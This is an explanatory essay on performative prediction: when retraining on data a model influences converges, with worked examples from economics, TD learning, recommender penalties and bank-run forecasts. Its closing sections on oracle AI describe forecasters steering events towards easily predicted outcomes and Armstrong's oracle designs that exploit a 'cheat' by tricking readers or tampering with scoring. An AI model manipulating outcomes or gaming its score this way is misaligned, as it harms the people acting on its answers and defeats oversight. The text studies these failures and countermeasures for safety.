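With several parameters, the test applies to the *eigenvalues* of the update map, the numbers that describe how its linear approximation stretches and rotates small disturbances. Full retraining settles only if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, while small gradient steps on squared error need only the real parts to be below 1. Suppose deploying the pair (x, y) produces data with mean (−2y, 2x). Each full retraining turns the pair by a right angle and doubles its length, so the pair spirals outwards. The eigenvalues are 2i and −2i, which have a real part of 0,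 and gradient steps with any η below 0.4 spiral inwards. Checking each parameter's influence on its own target would miss the feedback here, because each parameter affects only the other's target.

### Learning from an average of the past

Economists faced the same question when they asked whether people could learn an equilibrium from experience. QuantEcon's *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*, an online lecture on a book by Thomas Sargent, works through a 1982 market model by Margaret Bray. The price in each period is a + b × (expected price), plus random noise. Traders expect the next price to equal the average of past prices, with some weight on their initial belief. Their expectation converges to the equilibrium price a/(1 − b) if b is below 1.

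There is no lower limit on b because each new price moves a long-run average only slightly, so the traders take ever smaller steps. Economists derive their condition, called *E-stability*, by replacing these steps with continuous change in the belief, at a rate equal to the price it produces minus the belief itself. If traders instead expected the last price to repeat, that would be full retraining, and b would also have to be above −1.

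Learners can take a long time to approach a learnable fixed point. In QuantEcon's simulation, a is 5, b is 0.7, and the traders give their initial belief the weight of 50 observations. After 400 periods, 52% of the initial gap remains. Errors shrink at the usual statistical rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, only if b is below one half.

Economists also use learning to choose between equilibria. In one model of an economy with money, learners who fit past data reach the equilibrium with low inflation, and people in a 1993 laboratory experiment did the same. But the outcome can depend on the learning rule, so an E-stability check covers only the rules it describes. In another model, simulated traders settled on a pattern of trade that wasn't an equilibrium, while a different learning algorithm reached the true equilibrium in 25 of 30 runs.

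Retraining on all the data collected so far works much like Bray's averaging. With squared error, it sets the model to the average of all past outcomes. A less drastic version uses an equal mix of the last two datasets. In the example with s = −1.5, starting from 0 and 1, this gives 0.25, 0.06, 0.77, 0.38, 0.14 and 0.61, and the swings around 0.4 gradually shrink. This version settles for any s between −2 and 1. If s is above 1, no fixed weighting of past datasets helps, because they all reflect the same excessive response.

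Khorsandi and colleagues studied such mixtures in general, using a different measure of feedback. They assumed that the loss has bounded slopes, which isn't true of the worked example. They report that averaging the last two datasets raises the feedback level at which they can guarantee convergence from 1 to about 1.155. They also proved that, in the setting of Perdomo and colleagues, there are problems where no mixture of past datasets can reduce the factor per round below half of εβ/γ.

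They tested the method on a simulated lender, using real credit records and having rejected applicants reapply with different details. They measured how much the loss changed each time deploying a model shifted the data. Training on two datasets instead of one cut this change nearly in half, especially in the early rounds. Adding more datasets helped less and less, while requiring more memory and computation.

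The deployment schedule matters too. Engineers can take several gradient steps on the same data before they deploy the model again. With K steps of size η between deployments, the slope from one deployment to the next is

s + (1 − s)(1 − η)^K

As K grows, this approaches s, the slope of full retraining. With s = −1.5 and η = 0.2, the loop settles with seven steps between deployments (slope −0.98) but diverges with eight (slope −1.08). In experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, it was generally better to deploy often when feedback was weak and less often when it was stronger. But deploying less often can also make a loop diverge, as it does in the example above.

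### Temporal-difference learning

Many reinforcement learning programs estimate the *value* of a state, which is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward. *Temporal-difference learning* trains the estimate for each state toward a target equal to the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. In this subsection, γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The update applies a stop-gradient to the target.

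A standard example has two states and a single parameter w. The program estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, and no reward ever arrives, so the correct value of w is 0. When the program updates the first state, its target is 2γw. With step size α, the update is

w → w + α(2γw − w)

The slope of the target is 2γ, so by the slope test, w shrinks to 0 if γ is below ½ and grows without limit if γ is above ½, whatever the step size. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so w doubles about every nine updates. This happens because raising the first state's estimate also raises the second's, which raises the target by more than the original change.

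Many systems compute the targets with a separate *target copy* of the model, which they update slowly. Suppose the copy stays frozen for K steps and then takes on the current parameters. This is the same arrangement as K steps between deployments, so the slope from one refresh to the next is

2γ − (2γ − 1)(1 − α)^K

For γ above ½, this exceeds 1 for every K. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and K = 10, w grows by a factor of 1.52 over ten steps, compared with 2.16 without the copy. The estimates still diverge, but more slowly. A copy that moves gradually towards the current parameters also fails to prevent divergence here, because it doesn't change how the two estimates depend on w.

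A target copy does help in other ways. While the copy is frozen, each fit is an ordinary regression on fixed labels. Moving the copy gradually also damps overshooting. In the example with s = −1.5, if engineers refit the model completely each time but move the copy only a fifth of the way towards the new model, the copy follows the small-step sequence 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and settles at 0.4. Freezing the copy and rarely refreshing it, but replacing it all at once, doesn't damp overshooting because it amounts to full retraining.

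Training on the second state as well stops the divergence in the two-state example. Suppose the episode ends there with no reward, so that its target is 0. Its estimate is 2w, which changes by two units for each unit of w, so an update changes w by −4αw. With γ = 0.9, updating the first state changes w by only +0.8αw. If a program updates the states as often as it visits them, each gets half the updates and w goes to 0. w diverges only if the first state gets more than five-sixths of the updates, which can happen when a program learns from stored or selected records instead of from its own current behaviour.

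### When no stable prediction exists

All of these tests assume that a fixed point exists. A hard threshold can remove it, as it did for the drivers who all switch roads when the forecast reaches one half. Suppose doctors treat a patient only when the predicted risk of an illness is above 0.5, and treatment lowers the true risk from 0.8 to 0.1. A prediction of 0.5 or below then leads to a true risk of 0.8, and any higher prediction leads to a true risk of 0.1, so no prediction matches the risk it produces. Full retraining alternates between 0.8 and 0.1.

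Small steps keep the loop near the threshold, although they don't create a stable prediction. Each update raises the prediction when it is below 0.5 and lowers it when it is above 0.5.

Such thresholds are common. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of jumps like this in medicine, education and online search. In Wisconsin's public schools, for example, a system predicted which students would graduate, and those with predicted scores below a cutoff got extra help. The actual chance of graduating jumped at that cutoff.

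### When a stable model is hard to find

Even if the data respond smoothly, so that a stable model must exist, it may be too hard to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues compared the search for one to finding a Nash equilibrium, and it is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ slightly exceeds 1.

*PPAD* is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In a typical one, a short program describes an enormous set of one-way paths by giving the points just before and after any given point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of that path or any other. The path must end because no point has two predecessors, so it can't run back into itself, but following it to the end may take an astronomical number of steps. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in the class, including finding Nash equilibria. PPAD-hardness is strong evidence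 that a problem is difficult, but it doesn't prove that no fast method exists.

The central step of the proof uses damping in reverse. Take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and suppose that deploying the model x makes every data point equal to

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

With squared error, retraining replaces x with g(x), and g has the same fixed points as T. If T stretches distances at most fivefold and λ is 0.01, then g stretches them by a factor of at most 1.04. The problem is as hard as before, even though the feedback is barely above 1. However, g moves each point only a hundredth as far as T does, so an approximate fixed point of g has to be a hundred times as accurate.

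The problem stays hard even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly, if each parameter has to stay between a lower and an upper limit. Solving a set of linear equations would be enough if there were no limits. The limits make it necessary to work out which parameters end up at a limit as well, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about computation. It applies to methods that can learn about the loop only by choosing a model and seeing what one round of retraining produces from it. In the worst case, the number of trials these methods need grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even with feedback only slightly above 1. This rules out a retraining schedule that works quickly for every loop, but it doesn't show that loops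 in practice resemble the hard cases.

### Stable mixtures of models

Both obstacles disappear if the designer may choose at random among several models. A *mixture* is a set of models with a probability for each. Its *stability gap* is the average loss of its models on the data they produce, minus the lowest average loss that any single model would have on the same data. The mixture is ε-stable if this gap is at most ε. From here on, ε denotes this accuracy instead of the sensitivity of the data.

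In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo proved that ordinary learning methods produce such mixtures. A learning method's *regret* is its total loss over a series of rounds, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. For a *no-regret* method, the average regret per round goes to zero even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model. Deploying a model and collecting the data it causes is a special case of this. A mixture that gives equal probability to every model the method deployed has a stability gap of at most the average regret, apart from sampling noise, which averages out.

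The argument holds even if the data respond strongly or discontinuously to the model. It also covers several companies whose models affect the same population, and populations that react to the whole history of models. When populations react to the history, the guarantee applies to the sequence of models, not to a mixture deployed later. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps has no regret if the loss is convex, and retraining on all past data has no regret if the loss is strongly convex.

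In the doctor example, retraining on all past data means predicting the average risk so far. The sequence below starts with a prediction of 0.5.

| Round | Prediction | Treated? | True risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | no | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | no | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.567 | yes | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | no | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.52 | yes | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.45 | no | 0.8 |

After seven rounds the average is exactly 0.5, and the pattern of treatment repeats. Each block of seven rounds has four without treatment and three with it, and the predictions approach 0.5.

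This suggests a mixture that predicts just below 0.5 with probability 4/7 and just above 0.5 with probability 3/7. To check it, let a be the probability of the lower prediction. Predictions near 0.5 miss the true risk by 0.3 without treatment and by 0.4 with it, so the average squared miss is 0.09a + 0.16(1 − a). The best single prediction for the same patients is their average risk, which leaves 0.49a(1 − a). The difference is

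(0.7a − 0.4)²

This is zero only at a = 4/7. If the two predictions are 0.499 and 0.501, the stability gap is about 0.0007. Moving them closer to 0.5 makes the gap arbitrarily small, but it never reaches zero because the higher prediction has to stay above the threshold. Farina and Perdomo give another example in which mixtures can get arbitrarily close to stability without reaching it.

Their main result in that paper is an algorithm that needs about d·log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. Regret-based methods may need a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/ε. This matters because a large platform might have plenty of data but be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They also proved that for high accuracy no method can do substantially better than their algorithm in the worst case.

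The algorithm repeatedly narrows the set of candidate models. After each deployment, the slope of the loss on the resulting data shows which direction would have improved the fit, and the algorithm discards the candidates on the other side. Once the remaining region is small enough, it stops deploying and calculates probabilities for the models it has already tried.

With one parameter, the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible predictions. In the doctor example, it first deploys 0.5, where the true risk is 0.8, so it discards everything below 0.5. It then deploys 0.75, where the risk is 0.1, and discards everything above 0.75. It continues with 0.625 and 0.5625, and reaches 0.501 on the tenth deployment. The prediction of 0.5 is too low by 0.3, and 0.501 is too high by about 0.4. These errors again balance when 0.5 is chosen with probability about 4/7 and 0.501 with probability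 about 3/7.

The average of the models in a mixture is not always stable when deployed as a single model. Farina and Perdomo proved that it is stable if εβ/γ, with ε in its earlier meaning, is at most 1 and the mixture satisfies a slightly stronger version of stability, which their algorithm provides. In the doctor example, the average prediction is about 0.5, but deploying it alone leads either to no treatment and a risk of 0.8 or to treatment and a risk of 0.1.

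The guarantees also require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters. Farina and Perdomo constructed a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a stability gap of at least ¼. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the guarantees don't extend to them.

Even when a stable mixture exists, it can predict poorly. In the doctor example, every patient gets a predicted risk of about 50%, but the actual risk is 80% for four-sevenths of the patients and 10% for the rest, and who gets treated is random. The expected squared error is 0.25, the same as for predicting a coin toss. The mixture still passes a stability test, because no single prediction would have fitted the pooled records better. Separating the records by model version would reveal the problem.

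Farina and Perdomo suggest that their theorem helps explain why common learning methods don't cause runaway feedback. Whether it does depends on what counts as runaway, because the theorem for gradient descent assumes that the parameters stay within fixed limits. In the earlier example with s = 1.2, suppose θ has to stay between 0 and 10. Training pushes θ up to 10, where the data have a mean of 13. The best value within the limits is still 10, so this model is stable by definition, although only the limit stopped θ from growing.

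## Holding a strongly self-influenced loop in place

When the target moves in the same direction as the model and by more than the model does, taking small steps or averaging past data can't make the loop settle. For such loops, Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proposes either penalising large predictions or rescaling the model after each round. Both work at any positive feedback strength, whereas the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires weak feedback. However, the remedies rely on much stronger assumptions about how people respond.

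### One round with a penalty

Hardt assumes that the average outcome is a weighted sum of an outside signal and the deployed prediction. For a video of quality q and a prediction h,

average watch time = αq + βh

The weight α is positive, and β is now the feedback strength instead of the smoothness constant. The model may also change how many people see each video, as long as every video keeps some viewers.

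Let m be the current average watch time. Engineers choose the next prediction a to minimise the squared error plus a penalty δ times the squared prediction. Apart from noise that no prediction can remove, the loss for this video is

(a − m)² + δa²

Its slope is zero at a = m/(1 + δ). The number of viewers multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect where the minimum lies. One round of retraining is therefore

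h → (αq + βh)/(1 + δ)

The fixed point is αq/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies the distance to it by β/(1 + δ). The loop converges from any starting point if the absolute value of β is below 1 + δ.

With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, the fixed point is 0.1q/0.1 = q. If the quality is worth 10 minutes and the first prediction is 0, the next ones are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44. The error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each round, so it takes 22 rounds to get within a minute of the right answer. The fixed point equals q because the two weights add up to 1. With α = 0.2 and the same β, it would be 2q.

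When β = 3, α = 1 and q = 6, predictions that start at 0 become 6, 24 and 78 without a penalty. With δ = 5, they become 1, 1.5 and 1.75, halving their distance from the limit of αq/3, or 2 minutes, every round.

### Is the penalised result a solution?

When the model predicts 2 minutes, people watch for 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 minutes. In general, the outcome at the penalised fixed point is 1 + δ times the prediction. Refitting without the penalty would therefore change the model immediately, so the model is not performatively stable for the original squared error.

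The original problem has a stable point at αq/(1 − 3) = −αq/2. In the example this is −3 minutes, since 6 + 3 × (−3) = −3. Watch time can't be negative, and the sign matters in any application because the stable point ranks the best video last, whereas the penalised result ranks it first.

The penalised model may satisfy a shop or video site that only needs a good ordering, but it shouldn't satisfy a forecaster, because its forecast is too low by a factor of six and further retraining won't correct it. Hardt converts the penalised result to the stable point by multiplying it by (1 + δ − β)/(1 − β), which is −1.5 here and turns 2 into −3. Engineers can estimate the required β from successive versions of the model. But the conversion only calculates the stable point. If engineers deployed that model and resumed retraining without the penalty, any small error would triple each round. Anagnostides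 and colleagues also warn that extra regularisation, the general term for such penalties, may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

Setting δ equal to β makes the fixed point exactly αq. Each round then multiplies the error by β/(1 + β), which is below 1 for any positive β. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, reached a similar rule for models with many features. They judged each model by how well it would predict if it had no influence, and found that, with plenty of data, the best penalty is proportional to the average feedback strength. However, a single penalty can't correct feedback that varies between features. If β is 0.1 for half of the features and 0.3 for the rest, a penalty of 0.2 leaves some coefficients 9% too small and others 11% too large.

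Cyffers and colleagues also added artificial feedback to real records of house prices and law students. With 4,000 records per round, the best penalty rose as the feedback increased, as predicted. With only 100 law-school records, the best penalty fell as the feedback increased, because the penalty was also controlling noise. So the rule δ = β is a reasonable starting point only when data are plentiful.

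The effect of a penalty also depends on what it penalises. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) uses a penalty on the size of the model to move the fixed point, and a penalty on the model's change since the last round to reduce noise. Penalising change amounts to taking steps of size 1/(1 + δ), so it keeps the original fixed point but can't hold a loop with β = 3 in place.

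A penalty on change is still useful when feedback is weaker. Kabra and Patel show that if each round uses the same number of samples, sampling errors carry over between rounds and never die out. At β = 0.9, their formula gives a long-run variance about 5.3 times that of a single fit. Steadily increasing the penalty removes this remaining error.

### Keeping only the direction

Instead of choosing a penalty, engineers can rescale the model's predictions to a fixed length after every round. The predictions for all videos form a vector, whose length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Let q be the vector of true qualities, scaled to length 1, and let z be the vector of the deployed model's predictions, also of length 1. Each round replaces z with αq + βz, rescaled to length 1.

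Suppose two videos have qualities 0.6 and 0.8, with α = 1 and β = 3. The first model gives all its weight to the worse video.

| Round | Worse video (0.6) | Better video (0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.217 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.643 |
| 7 | 0.698 | 0.716 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The better video takes the lead in round 7. Hardt proves a bound on the angle φ between the model and the signal after t rounds:

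tan(φ_t/2) ≤ (β/(α + β))^t × tan(φ_0/2)

This holds for any positive α and any nonnegative β, unless the model starts in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. In the example, the factor is 0.75, so a model that starts at a right angle to the signal is within about 6.4 degrees of it after ten rounds. Stronger feedback slows convergence but never prevents it, because every round adds the same push towards q while rescaling keeps the model's own contribution at length β.

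Rescaling preserves the order of the videos and the ratios between their scores but discards the scores' overall size. Final scores of 0.6 and 0.8 could come from videos worth 3 and 4 minutes or 30 and 40 minutes. The fit before rescaling doesn't reveal the original size either, because it approaches (α + β)q, and most of that is feedback.

The bound doesn't cover negative feedback. With α = 1 and β = −3, a model equal to q produces −2q, which rescales to −q. The next round produces 4q, which rescales to q again, so the ranking reverses every round.

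### Feedback that varies

So far β has been the same for every video. If it varies, each video's penalised fixed point is αq/(1 + δ − β), with that video's own αq and β. Suppose αq, the outside part of the watch time, is 4 minutes for one video and 6 for another. The site promotes the 4-minute video heavily, so its β is 0.8, while the other's is 0.4. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 4/0.2 = 20 and 6/0.6 = 10 minutes. Both are accurate, but the worse video ranks higher.

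In this example, raising the penalty δ above 0.6 puts the better video first. With δ = 1, the predictions are 3.33 and 3.75. As δ grows, the differences in β matter less compared with 1 + δ.

Rescaling has no such setting. If the better video's feedback in the table were 1 instead of 3, the loop would end near 0.95 and 0.30, with the wrong video ahead. Hardt extends the angle bound to uneven feedback only by assuming that the feedback preserves the signal's direction and amplifies every direction at right angles to it by less than α + β. Real differences between videos give no reason to expect both conditions to hold.

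Feedback and quality can also change over time. If the size of β/(1 + δ) always stays below some fixed number less than 1, the starting model's influence fades, and the loop settles if conditions do. If conditions follow a seasonal pattern, the predictions eventually repeat too.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that part of the data comes from a source the model can't affect, such as fresh human text mixed into a language model's training data. If this source supplies a share w of the data, it multiplies the contraction factor of Perdomo and colleagues by 1 − w. An outside share of 40% lowers a factor of 1.5 to 0.9, so retraining converges. If the outside source keeps changing, the stable point moves and retraining lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss by a multiple of the initial error plus the distance that the stable point travels.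 The lag can be long, as in the earlier loop with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, where the prediction ends up ten rounds behind if q rises steadily.

### Probabilities and categories

For yes-or-no outcomes, the same equation can apply to the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a model reports log-odds h, and the true log-odds after deployment are s + βh, where s is the outside part. The logarithmic loss is lowest when the report matches the true probability, so retraining replaces h with s + βh. With s = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the log-odds settle at 0.4, a probability of about 60%.

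With several categories, the model gives each category a score, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Hardt shows that the update is again linear if people's response is linear in the scores after they are shifted to add up to zero.

These results are for training without a penalty, so β still has to be below 1. At β = 1.5, log-odds that start at 0 become 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625, and the probability climbs towards 100%. If the log-odds start at −1, the probability falls towards 0%. Adding a penalty on squared log-odds would keep the log-odds finite, but the fixed point would no longer be a simple multiple of s. Dividing the fitted log-odds by 1 + δ after each round would restore the earlier formula.

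### When retraining settles on something else

Hardt concludes that if a click is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. That follows from the equations, but they define the signal as whatever part of the outcome the model doesn't affect, which may not be quality alone. If a misleading thumbnail adds 5 minutes to a video worth 4 minutes, the loop treats it as a video worth 9.

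Online ratings show how such a bias can arise. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, model people who see the current average rating and shift their own ratings part of the way towards it. Suppose half of them privately rate a product 0.9 and ignore the average, while the other half privately rate it 0.5 and move 80% of the way. The true mean is 0.7. If the displayed average is x, the next rating is on average 0.5 + 0.4x, so the ratings settle at 0.833. The feedback is weak and the loop converges, but the result is too high because only the unhappy customers adjust their ratings. The product would therefore rank above one with a true mean of 0.75 whose happy and unhappy customers were equally influenced by the average.

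The signal may also respond to the model. Suppose α is still 0.1 and β is still 0.9, but viewers' taste moves a tenth of the way towards the prediction each round. If the taste starts at 10 and the prediction at 2, the next pairs are 9.2 and 2.8, then 8.56 and 3.44. Their sum stays at 12 while the gap between them shrinks, so both approach 6. The final forecast is accurate, but it depends as much on the arbitrary first prediction as on the viewers' original taste.

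The linear response is an even stronger assumption. Suppose the two videos in the β = 3 example are 10 minutes long, so watch time can't exceed 10 minutes, and their outside parts are 2 and 3 minutes. Without a penalty, both predictions rise to 10 and stay there, so the videos tie. With δ = 5, the predictions settle at 0.67 and 1, and people watch for 4 and 6 minutes. Watch time never reaches the cap, so the penalty works as intended.

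The penalty fails if people respond to the order of the predictions instead of their size. Suppose two videos are worth 4 and 5 minutes of viewing, the top position adds 6 minutes, and the worse video starts there. People watch it for 10 minutes and the other for 5. A penalty divides both predictions by the same number, so the worse video stays on top whatever δ is. Rescaling doesn't help either. The penalty holds a loop in place because smaller predictions have less influence, but shrinking the predictions doesn't reduce their influence on a page sorted by prediction. This is a serious problem for the example of clicks and display ranking. Farina and Perdomo likewise note that Hardt's results depend on a specific way of splitting the data's response into parts that do and don't depend on the model.

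The model must also be able to represent the signal. The number of viewers dropped out of the derivation because the engineers could fit each video separately. If two videos worth 4 and 10 minutes have to share one prediction, the best fit depends on how traffic is split between them, which the model affects. The best fit is 7 minutes when they get equal traffic and 4.6 when the worse one gets 90% of it.

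Chance also matters, but Hardt's main equations leave it out because they describe averages over unlimited data. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca, 2026) simulates individual users who choose whether to engage with each of several channels. The probability that a user engages with a channel depends on what their contacts did, the channel's current share of all engagement, and its quality. If quality has no weight, one channel eventually gets all the engagement. Any positive weight prevents permanent lock-in, so the long-run averages don't depend on the starting point.

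But the long-run behavior can take a very long time to appear. As the weight on quality approaches zero, the system spends almost all its time with one channel dominant. In simulations with 500 users and five channels, popularity followed quality closely when the weight on quality was 0.8. At 0.1, a lower-quality channel became highly popular in some runs. Ravazzi and colleagues also examined weekly views of 21 French news channels on YouTube. Most channels' average shares levelled off over about three years, which fits their model but doesn't show how much of the popularity came from feedback.

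They suggest reserving a fixed share of exposure for all channels regardless of popularity. This makes it easier to leave a monopoly, even when quality has no direct weight, though then it can't favour the better channel. On a page sorted by prediction, showing some videos in random positions would also give engineers data on how each video performs when it isn't at the top. A penalty or rescaling can't provide this data.

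## When a prediction can make itself true

In the concert example, 0.4 was the only forecast that could come true. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true once people heard them. Accuracy can't determine which one people get, because all of them would be accurate.

Economists first worried about the opposite problem, that a public forecast might never be right. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but loses a fifth of a point for every point that a published forecast gives them. A forecast of 60% leads to a result of 48%, and a corrected forecast of 48% leads to 50.4%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the claim that correct public predictions are impossible to Morgenstern in 1928. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, as well as Simon, answered it by using Brouwer's theorem to show that if the result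 changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is still correct after publication. In this example, that forecast is 50%.

The poll has only one correct forecast because voters react against it. Two different forecasts can both be correct only if raising the forecast from the lower to the higher raises the outcome by the same amount. A second correct forecast can therefore exist only if people's response strongly reinforces what they hear.

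### Two honest forecasts of a bank failure

Suppose a newspaper's model forecasts the probability p that a bank will fail. If p is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If p is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are both accurate, since each matches the probability it brings about. Retraining reaches one of them in a single round, and the starting forecast determines which. A model that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.05, and one that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.99. After that, the forecast stays the same because new data always match it. If the newspaper happened to train its first model during a panic, the model's forecasts would keep causing panics, and each later round of retraining would reproduce those forecasts.

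A forecaster that minimises squared error and takes its own influence into account does choose between the two. The expected squared error of an honest forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 at 0.05 and 0.0099 at 0.99. The forecaster therefore chooses 0.99, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than an unlikely one, and this makes the bank about twenty times as likely to fail. Logarithmic loss leads to the same choice, with an expected loss of 0.199 at 0.05 and 0.056 at 0.99. Unlike in the concert example, the forecaster's report is true, so a test of honesty wouldn't catch the problem.

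Oesterheld and colleagues give a smooth version, in which the probability of a bank run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. By the slope test, 0.1 and 0.9 attract and 0.6 repels, so retraining ends at 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and at 0.9 from any start above it. Both attracting points have an expected squared error of 0.09. The optimiser instead reports 1, which causes a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected squared error of 0.054.

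This pull towards the extremes occurs under any proper scoring rule, because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probability. The best-scoring honest forecast of a yes-or-no event is therefore always the highest or lowest one available. A designer can choose which of the two scores better. Adding a bonus of 1 whenever the bank survives, for example, keeps the rule proper, because at a fixed probability of failure the bonus doesn't depend on the report. An honest 0.05 then scores 0.9025 and an honest 0.99 scores 0.0001. But this rewards the forecaster for the bank's survival, and the designer would have to specify which outcomes are good for every question anyone might ask.

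### Systems that only answer questions

*Oracle AI* is a proposal to make very capable systems safer by having them only answer questions. Its weakness is that people act on the answers, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy might steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Hudson (2025) gives an extreme example in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is more predictable than a live one".

Armstrong compared four oracle designs in a numerical example. The oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and its loss is the squared difference between x and a random outcome whose average depends on x. Two announcements match the average they produce: −2, which repels because the average has slope 2 there, and 4, which attracts because the slope is about −0.83. Outcomes are much noisier at the upper end, so the expected loss is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. Armstrong also added a tiny region of zero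 loss around 2.5 to represent cheating, such as an answer that tricks the reader or tampers with the scoring.

| Design | How it sets its answer | Where it ends | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores its influence | Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Few possible answers | Tries 11 whole numbers, then keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
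| Many possible answers | Tries 101 values, then keeps the best | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Learns only from rounds in which nobody reads the answer | 1 | see below |

The oracle that ignores its influence behaves like the traders who averaged past prices. Its starting points are spread evenly over the range, and 30% of the range lies below the repelling point at −2, which fits the 30.7% of runs that got stuck at −5. Announcing −5 leads to an average outcome of −8, so −5 isn't a correct forecast. The oracle stops there only because it isn't allowed to give a lower answer.

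The other two searches reach lower loss but aren't reliably honest. Announcing −3 leads to an outcome of −4, but it ties with the honest −2 because outcomes at that end have no noise. The shorter list of answers avoids the cheat only because 2.5 isn't a whole number. Shortening the list protects against cheats only if they are rare, and it also limits how much information the oracle can give.

Training may not choose among self-fulfilling predictions at all. In Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an intern says that a machine that can predict anything will have to pick one of several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician replies that a learner that keeps correcting itself towards past observations doesn't pick anything, and might circle forever without reaching a fixed point. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where people earn money by correcting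 bad forecasts. A trader with influence over events could profit by making them surprising, which is the reverse of the bank forecaster's incentive.

Demski doesn't fully endorse any of the characters. Their disagreement is largely about the training procedure. Some methods search explicitly for fixed points and could select one by a chosen criterion, but this takes a lot of computation and ordinary supervised learning doesn't do it. Both the intern and the mathematician can be right about the bank example, because the optimiser selects 0.99 while retraining reaches whichever fixed point is nearest its starting point.

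### Taking away the self-model

An oracle can settle on a self-fulfilling prediction even if it has no representation of itself and can't work out what its answers will cause. The retrained bank model is just a number fitted to past outcomes, and it can still settle at 0.99. If operators keep asking a question, letting the world react, and asking again with fresh data, they carry out the iteration themselves.

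A more capable oracle could also reach a fixed point within a single answer. Suppose oracle A has no model of itself, but its data shows that oracle B's forecasts have always come true and that a minister will consult B tomorrow. To predict the rest of the week, A has to predict B's forecast. A false forecast would be inconsistent with B's record, so A revises its guess at B's forecast until it matches the events A predicts will follow. The result is a self-fulfilling forecast, and if A and B are copies of the same system, B may give the same one.

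Whether the oracle reaches a self-fulfilling prediction depends on how it builds its predictions. For example, the revisions could fail to converge because each change to B's forecast also changes the events being forecast. A system can make self-fulfilling predictions without being self-aware if it represents some predictor whose forecasts people follow and adjusts its beliefs until they are consistent.

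### Better scores and blocked gradients

The earlier results showed that changing the scoring rule only partly fixes the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues add that when there are three outcomes and the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

They also prove a bound that a reader can apply to a single forecast. With squared error, a yes-or-no event and an influence function whose slope is at most L, the optimal report p differs from the true probability by at most

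L × |p − ½|

If the slope is at most 0.3, a report of 0.8 is within 0.09 of the truth. The possible error is small for reports near one half and grows as they approach 0 or 1. In the simulations with five outcomes, half of the errors were above 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138, measured as distance across all five probabilities together. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in such toy settings.

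A stop-gradient on the outcome makes honest forecasts the stable ones, and it also removes the reward for choosing one fixed point over another. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer, since the starting point, rather than a goal, then determines which fixed point the model reaches. They find something similar in prediction markets, where the equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the forecast much. The objection is that a fixed point reached by chance can be just as harmful as a chosen one, for example if the newspaper trains its first model during a panic.

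### Learning only from answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle in Armstrong's example avoids the loop by predicting what would happen if 0 were announced instead of its answer. In each round, there is a one-in-ten chance that the system erases the answer before anyone can read it and announces 0. The oracle learns only from those rounds. Since its answer doesn't affect their outcomes, this is ordinary supervised learning, and the answer settles at 1, the average outcome after an announcement of 0. The penalty for missing that average falls to zero, leaving only the noise. Cheating at 2.5 doesn't help, because nobody reads the answer in the rounds used for training.

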